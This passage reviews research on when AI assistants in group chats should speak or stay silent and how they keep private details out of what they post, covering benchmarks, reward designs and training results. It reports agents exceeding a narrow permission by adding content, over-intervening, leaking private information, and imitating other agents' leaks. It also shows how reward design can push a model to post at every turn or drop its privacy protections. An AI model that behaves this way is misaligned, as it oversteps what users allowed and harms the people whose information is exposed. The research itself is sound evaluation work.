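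PITCH tests when to speak much more than whether to speak. The participants wrote the messages to be useful, and only 44 of the 1,091 judgments (4 per cent) were that a message should never appear. A model that eventually posted every message would therefore rarely be wrong about whether to post. Also, if anyone in the group would place a message, the main measures ignore any member who wants it kept out. If Lucy had said that the seafood list should never appear, a model could still get full marks by posting it after turn 22. In a chat that the three friends had shared for years, her objection might matter more than the choice of turn.

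### How far an assistant should go

An assistant that notices a problem can mention it, prepare a solution or carry one out. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this choice with 50 invented people, each with simulated email, calendar, chat, contacts, wallet and files. In one kind of case, a trip appears in the calendar, and the agent can look up which supplies the traveller lacks and whether it has permission to buy them. If it doesn't have permission, it can send a reminder but shouldn't buy anything.

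The benchmark has 400 scenarios, in which events unfold step by step. At each *checkpoint*, the agent sees what has happened so far, searches for more information if it wants to, and makes one response or none. Pei and colleagues sort the responses into four levels:

| Level | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0, observation | Reads or searches, but doesn't intervene | It checks the calendar and says nothing |
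| L1, attention | Points something out to the user | It sends a reminder |
| L2, preparation | Gets something ready without committing the user | It drafts an email |
| L3, execution | Changes the user's commitments or affects other people | It sends the email or makes a payment |

Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models, giving each response one verdict. They could accept silence as well as action. When they rejected an intervention, they recorded whether it came too early or too late, or did too little or too much. They accepted 72.9 per cent of responses from Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model, and 30.4 per cent from GPT-OSS-20B, the worst. Of the rejected responses, 61.2 per cent came too early or did too much.

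A low miss rate can mislead. Qwen3.8-27B never stayed silent when the annotators wanted help, but only because it hardly ever stayed silent. It chose L0 in 0.4 per cent of its responses, and the annotators accepted just 55.1 per cent of all its responses.

Pei and colleagues also compared pairs of models at the same checkpoints, where the same annotator judged both. Qwen3.8-27B intervened 27 percentage points more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, and annotators accepted its responses 14 points more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 29 points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but annotators accepted its responses 15 points less often. Compared with Flash, its rate of acceptable interventions was 6 points higher and its rate of acceptable silences was 21 points lower.

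The models in each pair differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of speaking more. A likely explanation is that the smaller Qwen had often done too little, so it had more to gain from intervening, whereas Gemini 3.8 Flash was already silent at many of the right moments. If so, developers need to know which mistakes an assistant makes before they can tell whether it should speak more or less.

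HALO also tests whether agents respect limits on their permission. In one family scenario, the agent was allowed to send only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 5.5 both found this restriction. Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly those words, and the annotator accepted the message. Claude Opus 5.5 added a name, a location and a request about Saturday morning, which probably made the message easier to understand, but the annotator rejected it as excessive.

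An agent can search somebody's messages and wallet, say nothing and still get full credit for restraint. Gemini 3.8 Flash used an average of nearly 17 commands before its accepted silences, more than it used before its accepted interventions. This scoring makes sense if one person owns everything the agent searches and has allowed the search, but in a family chat, people may object to the search itself.

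The agents also seemed to need information from relevant records or files. Annotators accepted 59 per cent of reminders from agents that had read such material and 41 per cent of reminders from agents that had not. The gap shrank to about 9 points after Pei and colleagues adjusted for the checkpoint and the model. A group that restricts what its assistant reads may therefore get worse interruptions unless it also limits the subjects the assistant may speak about.

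The annotators were outsiders with broadly similar backgrounds, judging on behalf of fictional people. They could check whether a payment exceeded a person's written permission, but they could only guess whether that person would have found a reminder annoying.

### Group discussions judged by models

*ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests intervention in group conversations. Its benchmark has 3,244 examples, each showing a conversation up to a particular turn. Of these, 2,444 come from real meetings and discussions of software problems on GitHub, and 800 come from invented conversations with a planted problem. Half are labelled "intervention" and half "silence". Intervention is correct only if the group has a problem, such as going in circles or forgetting a constraint, and isn't already sorting it out.

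Several language models labelled the examples, then two doctoral students reviewed the unclear cases and settled 694 of them. Nobody who took part in the conversations supplied a label. Another language model, GPT-5.4-Nano, judged the tested models' responses.

Yang and colleagues used the benchmark to test a method, also called ProACT, in which a model diagnoses the group's problem before deciding whether to speak. GPT-5.4 spoke on 39.3 per cent of the turns labelled "silence" with this method and on all of them without it. But ProACT explicitly allowed silence, while the ordinary version just generated the next assistant message. The comparison may therefore show little more than that a model speaks less when it is allowed to stay silent.

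The judge seems to have been lenient. It approved 65.2 per cent of the ordinary replies on turns labelled for silence and 83.5 per cent of ProACT's silences on turns labelled for intervention. Some turns may well allow either choice, but if most do, the labels are a poor guide to when an assistant should speak. The people in those meetings could have said whether they wanted help. Their views matter particularly for disagreements, since Team Agent mistook lively discussions for disputes that needed settling.

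The even split between labels prevents a model that always stays silent from scoring well, but it also obscures how ProACT might perform in an ordinary chat. The published figures imply that it spoke on roughly 72 per cent of turns labelled "intervention". In a conversation of 1,000 turns, of which 50 needed intervention, the same proportion as in the Jarvis dataset, it would speak on about 36 of those 50 and on 373 of the other 950. Nine in ten of its messages would therefore come on turns labelled for silence.

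### Robots that speak to strangers

*PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five services that process sound and video in real time and could run a robot in a shop, restaurant or reception area. Each service watched recordings and could speak at any moment. In 50 clips, people were going about ordinary activities such as reading or talking to a companion, so anything the service said was a false alarm. In another 100, someone was in danger, such as a child climbing a shelf while the adult looked away. In 50 more, a person turned down an offer of help.

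| Service | Spoke when nobody needed help | Spoke when there was a danger | Average score for replies after a refusal (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 22% | 24% | 2.66 |
| Gemini Live | 24% | 17% | 2.63 |
| MOSS Live | 42% | 20% | 2.53 |
| Qwen Omni | 50% | 31% | 2.56 |
| GPT Realtime | 66% | 49% | 2.57 |

GPT Realtime spoke up about danger most often, but it also had the most false alarms. Four of the five services spoke more often when nothing was wrong than when somebody was at risk. Raising the threshold for speaking wouldn't fix this, because it would probably cut warnings as well as false alarms. One possible cause is that these services are built to reply when somebody stops talking, so they could respond to two visitors chatting but would miss a child climbing silently.

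Feng and colleagues also played each clip with a spoken question at the end about whether the service should intervene. The services' answers averaged between 2.16 and 2.74 out of 3 for harmless scenes, but only 0.23 to 1.56 for dangerous ones. A service that almost always said no would produce much the same pattern, so the high scores on harmless scenes are weak evidence that the services can tell when to stay silent.

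After a refusal, the service's reply scored 3 for briefly acknowledging the refusal and withdrawing, 2 for acknowledging it but offering something more, and 1 for continuing to press. Averages above 2.5 are encouraging, but the test covers only the moments after the refusal, so it doesn't measure whether a robot would approach the same visitor again ten minutes later. AI video generators made all the clips in these three tests, and a language model scored the replies.

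### Refusals that last

Somebody who asks an assistant to stop posting reminders expects it to still remember the request a week later. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of memory with four simulated users, each of whom had 99 sessions with an agent over four simulated months. The users showed through their reactions how they wanted the agent to behave, including how often it should contact them unasked. Some of their preferences differed between work and personal life, and some changed over time.

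Without any memory, agents chose the right setting 49.6 per cent of the time, compared with 45.2 per cent for random guesses. Three memory systems that searched for relevant records did no better. A fourth, which kept its notes in a file that the agent always read, raised the figure to 59.2 per cent. Agents almost always chose correctly when the researchers told them what the user wanted, so most of the difficulty lay in learning and recalling the preference.

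In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder from the agent. All four systems had stored the objection, but only the file showed it to the agent before its next decision. One of the other three retrieved the old reminder without the objection. With all three, the agent went back to contacting the user often.

The file caused the agent to wrongly apply a user's work preferences to personal life, or the reverse, in 27 per cent of cases where the two differed. Such an assistant might stop posting in a family chat because somebody had silenced it in a team channel, or start posting at work because the family enjoyed its jokes.

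Models seem to follow a refusal when it is included in their instructions. In *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), agents tried to cancel subscriptions for users while companies offered discounts or pauses to keep the users from leaving. When the user's instructions ruled out such offers in advance, none of 1,343 attempts by 17 models ended with the agent accepting one.

Whether a user's refusal stays in the model's context depends on the software around the model. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, inspected the code and prompts of twelve open-source projects for personal agents. In one companion agent, turning down a game only delays the next invitation. One assistant relies on a prompt instruction not to repeat a refused offer, so a model that ignores the instruction will ask again. Researchers therefore need to test complete products as well as models.

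### The same message in different spaces

None of these benchmarks tests the same message in spaces that belong to different people. Researchers could do this with groups that already share a chat or document. Every member would have to agree, and the group would choose past conversations and remove anything it wanted to keep private. The researchers would then offer the assistant the same true and useful message, such as "The hall has to be paid for by Friday," in each space.

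| Space | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|
| The organiser's private notes | Read and write |
| A friends' chat about a party | Read and post |
| The same chat, with a different permission | Read, but post only when somebody mentions it |
| A family chat in which relatives are remembering someone whose funeral is in the hall | Read and post |
| A budget that one colleague is still drafting | Comment privately to that colleague |

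The message reveals nobody's secrets, so a benchmark of disclosure would not penalise it in any of the five spaces. A model that considered only relevance might post it in all of them. The most informative result would compare how much the model's behaviour changed between spaces with how much the members' wishes changed.

Every member would judge each message privately. They could say whether it should appear now, later, only to a particular person or never. They could also say whether they minded the assistant reading the material it needed to write the message. The researchers should report how often at least one member wanted a message kept out, since an average can hide one person's strong objection. They should also count posting without permission as a separate failure, so that a very useful message couldn't make up for it.

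The test would need many messages that people don't want. Participants asked to write helpful messages are unlikely to produce these, so real assistants' unwanted suggestions would be a better source. The conversations should also include long stretches in which the assistant should stay silent, so that researchers can tell how many unwanted messages a group would get in an ordinary week. Researchers would need about 200 messages in each space to distinguish one where members accept 90 per cent of messages from one where they accept 80 per cent. They would need more if several messages came from the same group, because its members' judgments would tend to be similar.

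In the second part of the test, one member would tell the assistant not to post reminders in the chat. The researchers would check whether it still complied after 100 more messages, a week later, after a software update, and after another member had praised its reminders. It should still answer direct questions, and it shouldn't apply the instruction to other groups. The group would decide beforehand who could cancel the instruction.

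Small failure rates matter here too, because an assistant that respects a refusal 98 per cent of the time has only a 36 per cent chance of keeping to it through 50 opportunities to break it. The researchers should therefore report how long refusals last as well as how often the assistant obeys them.

The families who care most about their privacy would be the least likely to take part. Some might agree if the test ran on their own computer and sent the researchers only the scores. People judging an old conversation also can't tell whether they would have written the same things with an assistant present. The groups could find out by using the assistant for a few weeks and letting it post in only some of them.

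## Training models to hold back

When tests show that an assistant speaks too often or reveals too much, its developer can try to train it to hold back. The assistant has to learn to stay silent when people wouldn't want a message, and to leave out details the readers shouldn't have when it does post. It can learn either skill without the other. For example, an assistant that posts only once a month might still use that post to mention Ben's hospital appointment. Researchers have mostly trained the two skills separately.

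### Silence as an answer

Language models write one *token*, or small piece of text, at a time. Ordinary training rewards the best reply to a prompt, on the assumption that there should be one. To make silence possible, developers reserve one token to mean "say nothing". After each message in a chat, the model produces either that token, in which case nothing appears, or the beginning of a post. Developers then *fine-tune* the model, or train it further, on conversations that mark each turn as one for speaking or for silence.

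In *DiscussLLM*, Patel, Melvin and colleagues (2025) used a language model to generate such conversations from questions on Yahoo! Answers. Each has two to six people and an assistant called Nexus, which speaks once, for example to correct a fact or define a term. The researchers used 88,000 samples to train and test two designs. In one, a single model decided whether to speak and wrote the message. In the other, a small classifier decided whether to speak, and a larger model ran only when a message was needed. The classifier took about a fifth as long per turn.

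The single model stayed silent on 97 per cent of the turns where silence was correct and the classifier on 93 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for a model without this training. Patel and colleagues call this measure "interruption accuracy", but it excludes the turns on which Nexus should have spoken.

*When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake. Its 216,799 examples come from 16,000 invented conversations, also based on Yahoo! Answers. The people in them argue, tell stories and sometimes contradict or ignore the assistant. The assistant makes 86 per cent of its contributions without first being addressed by name, so a model has to infer from the conversation that it should speak.

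Nama and colleagues fine-tuned several models on these examples. They then trained one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, further with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries out responses and gets a numerical score for each. According to *Why2Speak* (2026), which uses the same data, about 13 per cent of the turns call for speaking. The last two columns of the table use that share to estimate what would happen over 1,000 turns.

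| Llama 3.1 8B | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Useful posts | Unwanted posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73% | 13% | 113 | 636 |
| After fine-tuning | 4% | 52% | 62 | 38 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 23% | 19% | 106 | 197 |

Fine-tuning made the model much quieter, but it then missed half of its opportunities to help. Reinforcement learning recovered 44 useful posts but added 159 unwanted ones, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than three and a half times as bad as a false alarm. When Priya was working alone, a miss was three times as bad, so even she would be slightly better off with the quieter version, and its advantage would be much greater with her five flatmates involved.

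Reinforcement learning made the model speak more, which is surprising because the scoring deducted extra points for false alarms. Other parts of the score, such as partial credit for speaking slightly too early, may have outweighed this penalty. Giving that credit seems risky, since the models in the PITCH tests already tended to post too soon.

When the same model had to learn to write the message as well as decide whether to send it, its miss rate rose to 77 per cent. Silence is much easier to learn because it is always the same token, while every message is different. This is a good reason to train the decision to speak separately from the writing.

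### What invented conversations leave out

Invented conversations give researchers plenty of examples without exposing anyone's messages, but the labels only record where one language model placed an assistant's lines in a made-up exchange. In an example from *DiscussLLM*, two people believe that America's emergency number, 911, comes from the Titanic. The assistant, Nexus, replies with some history of the number but never mentions the ship. A third member of the group, who had credited telephone operators instead, thanks it for the correction. Real people might have asked what was wrong with the Titanic story, or resented the interruption.

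The conversations also give the assistant too many reasons to speak. Nama and colleagues used a model to write theirs and told it to include one to three contributions from the assistant, so only 2.8 per cent of the conversations have none. A real family might go for weeks without needing an assistant. A discussion based on a Yahoo! question is also unlike the one in which Nina and Daniel remember their mother, where a model would need to recognise that useful tips were out of place.

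A model's tendency to intervene may not carry over from one kind of discussion to another. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) tested whether models could identify when a human facilitator had stepped into an online discussion. Without special training, some models intervened constantly and others hardly ever. Most intervened too much in the one dataset with a traditional forum structure and too little in the others. Developers who train an assistant on one kind of conversation therefore need to test it on the kind its users have.

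### A small model in front of a larger one

*GroupGPT* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) splits the work among several models. A small one reads the last 20 messages and selects one of six actions: staying silent, giving emotional support, making a suggestion, correcting a fact, adding background or smoothing over a conflict. A second small model rewrites messages to make identifying details vaguer. If the first model selects any action other than silence, a much larger model in the cloud reads the rewritten conversation and writes the post. The small models are meant to run locally, so the cloud company gets only the rewritten text. The researchers estimate that this setup also uses about a third as many tokens as giving the whole job to the large model.

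The small model learned when to speak from MUIR, a dataset of 2,500 segments from nearly 50 real group chats whose members had all agreed to the research. These conversations are more realistic than invented ones, but the labels are less convincing as a guide to restraint. GPT-4o proposed where an assistant should speak, and three people corrected the labels for the 500 segments in the test set. The labelling deliberately favoured speaking, because the researchers wanted to avoid missing moments when the assistant should speak and expected the later stage to filter out unnecessary posts.

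The trained model chose correctly between speaking and silence 83 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for GPT-4o. Shen and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's low score to it being too conservative, though many groups might prefer that caution. If the random baseline picked evenly among the six actions, the published figures imply that about 64 per cent of the test segments called for speaking, so a program that always spoke would have beaten GPT-4o.

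Shen and colleagues also tried the system with 30 people, who discussed topics such as sport, gaming and their studies in groups of five and then all together. Afterwards, 64 per cent said it joined in at the right moments. In another comparison, participants rated its timing 4.38 out of 5 with the small model deciding when to speak and 3.11 without it. Removing the model that rewrites private details raised the average rating from 4.57 to 4.64, probably because the rewriting loses some useful information. A developer who trained or designed the system only to please these users would therefore remove their privacy protection.

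The rewriting protects people from the cloud company but does little to protect them from one another. If the assistant told Ruth's family chat that "a relative" was seeing "a specialist", the neighbour who looks after the garden would still know the relative was Martin.

### A reward for one turn in a group chat

Reinforcement learning can produce an assistant that talks too much or one that never speaks, depending on which outcomes earn or lose points. Suppose Priya's flatmates are discussing the glass collection again, and there is a 30 per cent chance that they want the assistant to post the date. The table compares three ways to score its decision. The last uses the penalties given earlier for the group, 6 units for a false alarm and 3 for a miss.

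| Outcome | Reward accepted help only | Penalise false alarms only | Penalise both mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| It posts, and they wanted help | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| It posts, and they didn't | 0 | −1 | −6 |
| It stays silent, and they wanted help | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| It stays silent, and they didn't | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average score for posting** | +0.3 | −0.7 | −4.2 |
| **Average score for silence** | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |

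If a model is rewarded only for accepted help, it learns to post at every turn, even when there is just a 1 per cent chance that anybody wants the message, because ignored messages carry no penalty. If it is penalised only for false alarms, it learns never to post, even when the chance is 99 per cent. Penalising both false alarms and missed chances to help teaches it to stay silent unless the chance exceeds 67 per cent, as in Horvitz's calculation.

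Fine-tuning on labelled turns can also make a model permanently silent. When 87 per cent of the turns call for silence, a model that can't tell which ones call for speech does best by never speaking. The two smallest models that Nama and colleagues fine-tuned never spoke.

The third scoring method is hard to apply in a real product because people give little feedback on silence. When the assistant posts, they may thank it, ignore it or tell it to be quiet. When it says nothing, nobody tells it that they would have liked a reminder. If the company records every silence as a zero, the penalty for a miss disappears, and the third column becomes a harsher version of the second.

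Some wrongly withheld messages show up later, for instance when Priya asks for the date an hour after the assistant decided not to post it. To find others, a developer could make the assistant send a random sample of the messages it would normally withhold, but the flatmates would have to put up with the unwanted ones. It would be kinder to show each flatmate a few withheld messages privately every month and ask which they would have wanted. The sample would have to exclude anything one flatmate had told the assistant in confidence.

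The table also treats each turn separately, so it can't reward the assistant for waiting to see whether a flatmate answers. A better method would score the whole conversation and could also give credit, as Claude Tag's rubric does, for leaving a question to someone better placed to answer.

### What models call private and what they reveal

An assistant that decides to speak must still decide what to include. Researchers originally tested models' discretion mostly by asking them questions. In 2024, Shao and colleagues used PrivacyLens, a benchmark of 493 situations, to test behaviour as well. It asks a model whether sharing some information would be acceptable, then has the model act as an agent and write the actual message. According to *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), good answers to the questions didn't reliably predict good behaviour, and leading models of the time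 leaked private information in more than a quarter of the interactions.

Newer models still have this problem, although the benchmark probably exaggerates it. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 leaked in 40 per cent of the PrivacyLens cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 51 per cent. They also found that some of the benchmark's labels are wrong. In one case, a woman asks an agent to email a fertility clinic the details it needs for a consultation. The labels count her available dates, her questions for the doctor and her partner's relevant medical history as secrets, so an agent that did what she asked would fail.

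IDP-Bench covers information that concerns several people at once, such as a group photo, a contact list or the notes of a meeting. Hussain and colleagues gave eight open models 97 invented situations. In more than 90 per cent of cases, six of the models recognised that the information belonged to more than one person. The models were worse at naming the others involved, and seven scored below 74 per cent. Five scored below 77 per cent when asked whether sharing would be appropriate.

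These scores probably overstate the models' ability. The correct answer to the question about shared ownership was always yes, and the correct answer about sharing was always no, so a model could do well on both without understanding them. The test also consists only of questions, and all eight models belonged to older families. Still, failing to name the other people is a serious weakness for an assistant in a group chat. If it doesn't recognise that Ruth's email about the hospital visit also concerns Martin, it can't take his wishes into account.

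### Three ways to reward discretion

CI-RL, Lan's 2025 training method, has the simplest reward. It uses one list of details to share and another of details to withhold, and the model gains or loses points according to which exact strings from the lists appear in its reply. Lan reports that the models remained about as useful as before.

Matching strings takes little compute and is easy to check, but it measures wording more than disclosure. If the forbidden string is "hospital appointment", a message that Ben is seeing a heart consultant on Thursday passes the check. Tamber and colleagues found that a tenth of the forbidden strings had four characters or fewer, such as "202", which could just as well be a room number. In 37 of the 729 examples, the lists of required and forbidden strings contradicted each other. One example, a hotel booking, had "250 attendees" on both lists.

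Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PrivAct*, used another language model to judge what each reply revealed and how helpful it was. Three models work in turn: the first writes a message, the second criticises it and the third revises it. In the reward for the final message, L is the share of the listed secrets that it reveals and H is its helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. With the main settings, the reward is

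−min(√L + H², 1) if the message leaks anything, and

b + (1 − b) × H² if it doesn't.

The number b is the score of a completely useless message that leaks nothing. If b is 0.45, a message that reveals one of four secrets scores −0.75 when it is half as helpful as it could be, and −1 when it is fully helpful. Without the leak, they would score 0.59 and 1. A leaking message thus loses points for being helpful, so the model can't make up for revealing a secret by doing the rest of the job well. Cheng and colleagues use the scores to pair better and worse responses to the same request, and train the models to prefer the better one.

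The value of b controls how much helpfulness the training sacrifices. Before training, the Llama 3.1 8B version leaked in 9.7 per cent of its replies and scored 0.71 for helpfulness. With b at zero, training raised helpfulness to 0.82 but raised leaks to 12.1 per cent. At 0.45, both measures were better than before training, with 6.3 per cent leaks and a helpfulness of 0.74. At 0.5, leaks fell to 4.5 per cent, but helpfulness dropped to 0.64. The test had only 99 cases and used PrivacyLens's flawed labels. When GPT-4o judged the version with b at 0.45, it found leaks in 9.9 per cent of the replies instead of 6.3.

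Tamber and colleagues based their reward on human judgments. They collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people. For each annotation, a person compared two messages that an agent might send in one of 1,350 invented situations. Annotators marked whether each message revealed something sensitive or omitted something the task needed, chose the better one and explained why. In one example, an aid worker asks for an email telling a logistics officer which households need extra rations. One version adds medical measurements that show which children are malnourished, and the annotator objects because the officer doesn't need them.

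During training, the model writes four new replies to the same request. A judge model reads the annotators' comments on the original pair and compares the new replies with one another. Very short replies lose points, because otherwise the model could avoid leaks by saying almost nothing. Tamber and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on the annotations, and this model scored replies without seeing the comments. The table shows how these methods and CI-RL affected one small model on 200 test cases, with GPT-5.5 for comparison.

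| Model | Leaked something | Omitted something needed | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 4B, before this training | 56% | 53% | 19% |
| With CI-RL | 38% | 62% | 22% |
| With the separate reward model | 28% | 62% | 26% |
| With a judge that reads the comments | 29% | 51% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23% | 18% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 with a prompt to protect privacy | 15% | 18% | 71% |

CI-RL and the separate reward model reduced leaks partly by making the model leave out more of what people needed. The judge that read the comments avoided this, probably because the comments explained which details mattered for the task. The comparison somewhat favours PrivacyAlign, since its annotations also guided the scoring of the test. The same small model leaked less and became slightly more helpful on PrivacyLens, which it hadn't trained on. Two other small models also became more helpful there, but their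 leaks fell by only two or three percentage points.

Even after the best training, two-thirds of the small model's replies still leaked or omitted something. GPT-5.5 did far better without that training, and a privacy prompt improved its results further. A developer who can afford a stronger model may gain more from using it than from training a weak one. Nobody has shown how much this training would improve the strongest models.

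All these methods also depend on which secrets the examples contain. The models that generated situations for PrivacyAlign repeatedly produced medical ones until Tamber and colleagues limited them. An assistant trained mainly on medical secrets, like one that relies on a fixed list of sensitive items, could be too strict about Martin's eye appointment and too lax about his lunch.

### When others start sharing

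An assistant that is discreet in a single email may behave differently in a group where others are confiding. *Got a Secret?* simulated 25 days on a Reddit-like site with 2,533 agents, each given the private details of an invented owner. Replies leaked something 12.8 per cent of the time when the previous reply in the thread had done so, and 1.6 per cent of the time when it had not.

Imitation is a plausible cause, but the subject of the thread may explain part of the difference. More than 16 per cent of posts in the introductions community leaked something, compared with under 2 per cent in some technical communities. A thread that invites agents to introduce themselves will produce repeated leaks even if no agent copies another. Researchers could separate the two causes by changing a single earlier reply and leaving the rest of the thread unchanged.

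Telling the agents to protect their owners' information helped some models much more than others. In separate tests, the instruction cut GPT-5's leaking posts from 2,296 to 482, but GPT-4o's only from 2,624 to 2,102. Most of those tests included planted posts that made sharing look normal, so training examples should include conversations where other people are being open. If Daniel tells the family chat about his debts, Nina may decide to talk about hers, but the assistant has no reason to respond with what it found in Ruth's inbox.

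### Whose approval should count

Every reward depends on someone's opinion of what the assistant did. In a group, that person could be the user who gave the instruction, the average member or the member most reluctant to involve the assistant, and the choice can determine whether the model learns to step in or hold back.

Suppose Priya asks the assistant to post a weekly list of who has skipped their turn to clean the kitchen. She would gain 3 units from it and four of her flatmates would gain half a unit each, but the fifth, Tom, would lose 4 because his name would always be on it. A reward based on Priya's approval would be +3, and one based on the group's average would be about +0.17. Only a reward based on the most reluctant member, at −4, would teach the assistant not to post the list.

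The user's approval is the easiest for companies to collect, because she gives the instructions and rates the results. But training on it alone teaches the assistant to serve whoever set it up, which often harms people who had no say. Averaging everyone's approval takes the whole group into account but lets many small benefits outweigh one person's humiliation. Basing the reward on the most reluctant member prevents that but can silence the assistant almost completely. If each of six people has an independent 20 per cent chance of objecting to a message, at least one will object to about 74 per cent of messages. Tom's objection may also be a poor one, because the others have a fair complaint about the kitchen.

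It makes more sense to weigh people's reactions according to what the assistant is doing. For a private reminder to Tom, his reaction should count most. When the assistant passes on information about someone, that person's objection should be decisive, except in an emergency. For ordinary posts, such as the date of the glass collection, averaging everyone's reactions is reasonable as long as a strong objection counts heavily.

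PrivacyAlign can't settle such questions for a particular group, because its annotators were outsiders judging invented people. Any two annotators agreed about 78 per cent of the time on whether a message leaked something. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that some of the disagreement may be legitimate and that a single reward can hide it. But their judge uses each annotator's explanation, so one person's good reason can influence the result even if the majority missed it. Real groups will rarely produce enough feedback to train a model, but they can give their assistant explicit instructions.

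### Training and fixed permissions

Training is most useful in situations that nobody thought to write a rule about. No list of permissions would mention recipe cards, but a well-trained model might recognise that a brother and sister don't want advice just then. Permissions also can't help a model judge whether a joke is good or how much of a long email a colleague needs to know.

However, training only makes a mistake less likely. When Cheng and colleagues generated ten replies to each request, the version of PrivAct that leaked in 6.3 per cent of replies leaked at least once in 32 per cent of cases. An assistant that handles the same secret every day gets many chances to reveal it. Group members also can't inspect what a model has learned, and the next version may behave differently. If ordinary software never gives the assistant a document, the assistant can't quote it, however openly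 others in the chat are talking.

Fixed permissions also have drawbacks. If Ruth's assistant can't use her inbox in the family chat, Daniel may book his trip to the coast on the day of Martin's appointment. Ruth could instead let the software pass on only the date, time and place of hospital visits that Martin has agreed to share. The assistant wouldn't have access to the diagnosis while working in the chat, so it wouldn't need the discretion to withhold it. It would still need judgement to decide whether to tell everyone about Tuesday's appointment or remind Ruth to do it herself.

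If a family wants the assistant to reply only when asked, software should block its other messages, because even a well-trained model will sometimes reply without being asked. If they have invited it to join in, training can help it judge when to speak. But a model trained to stay silent still has to read every message to decide whether to speak, so people who object to the reading need a permission setting that blocks its access to the messages.
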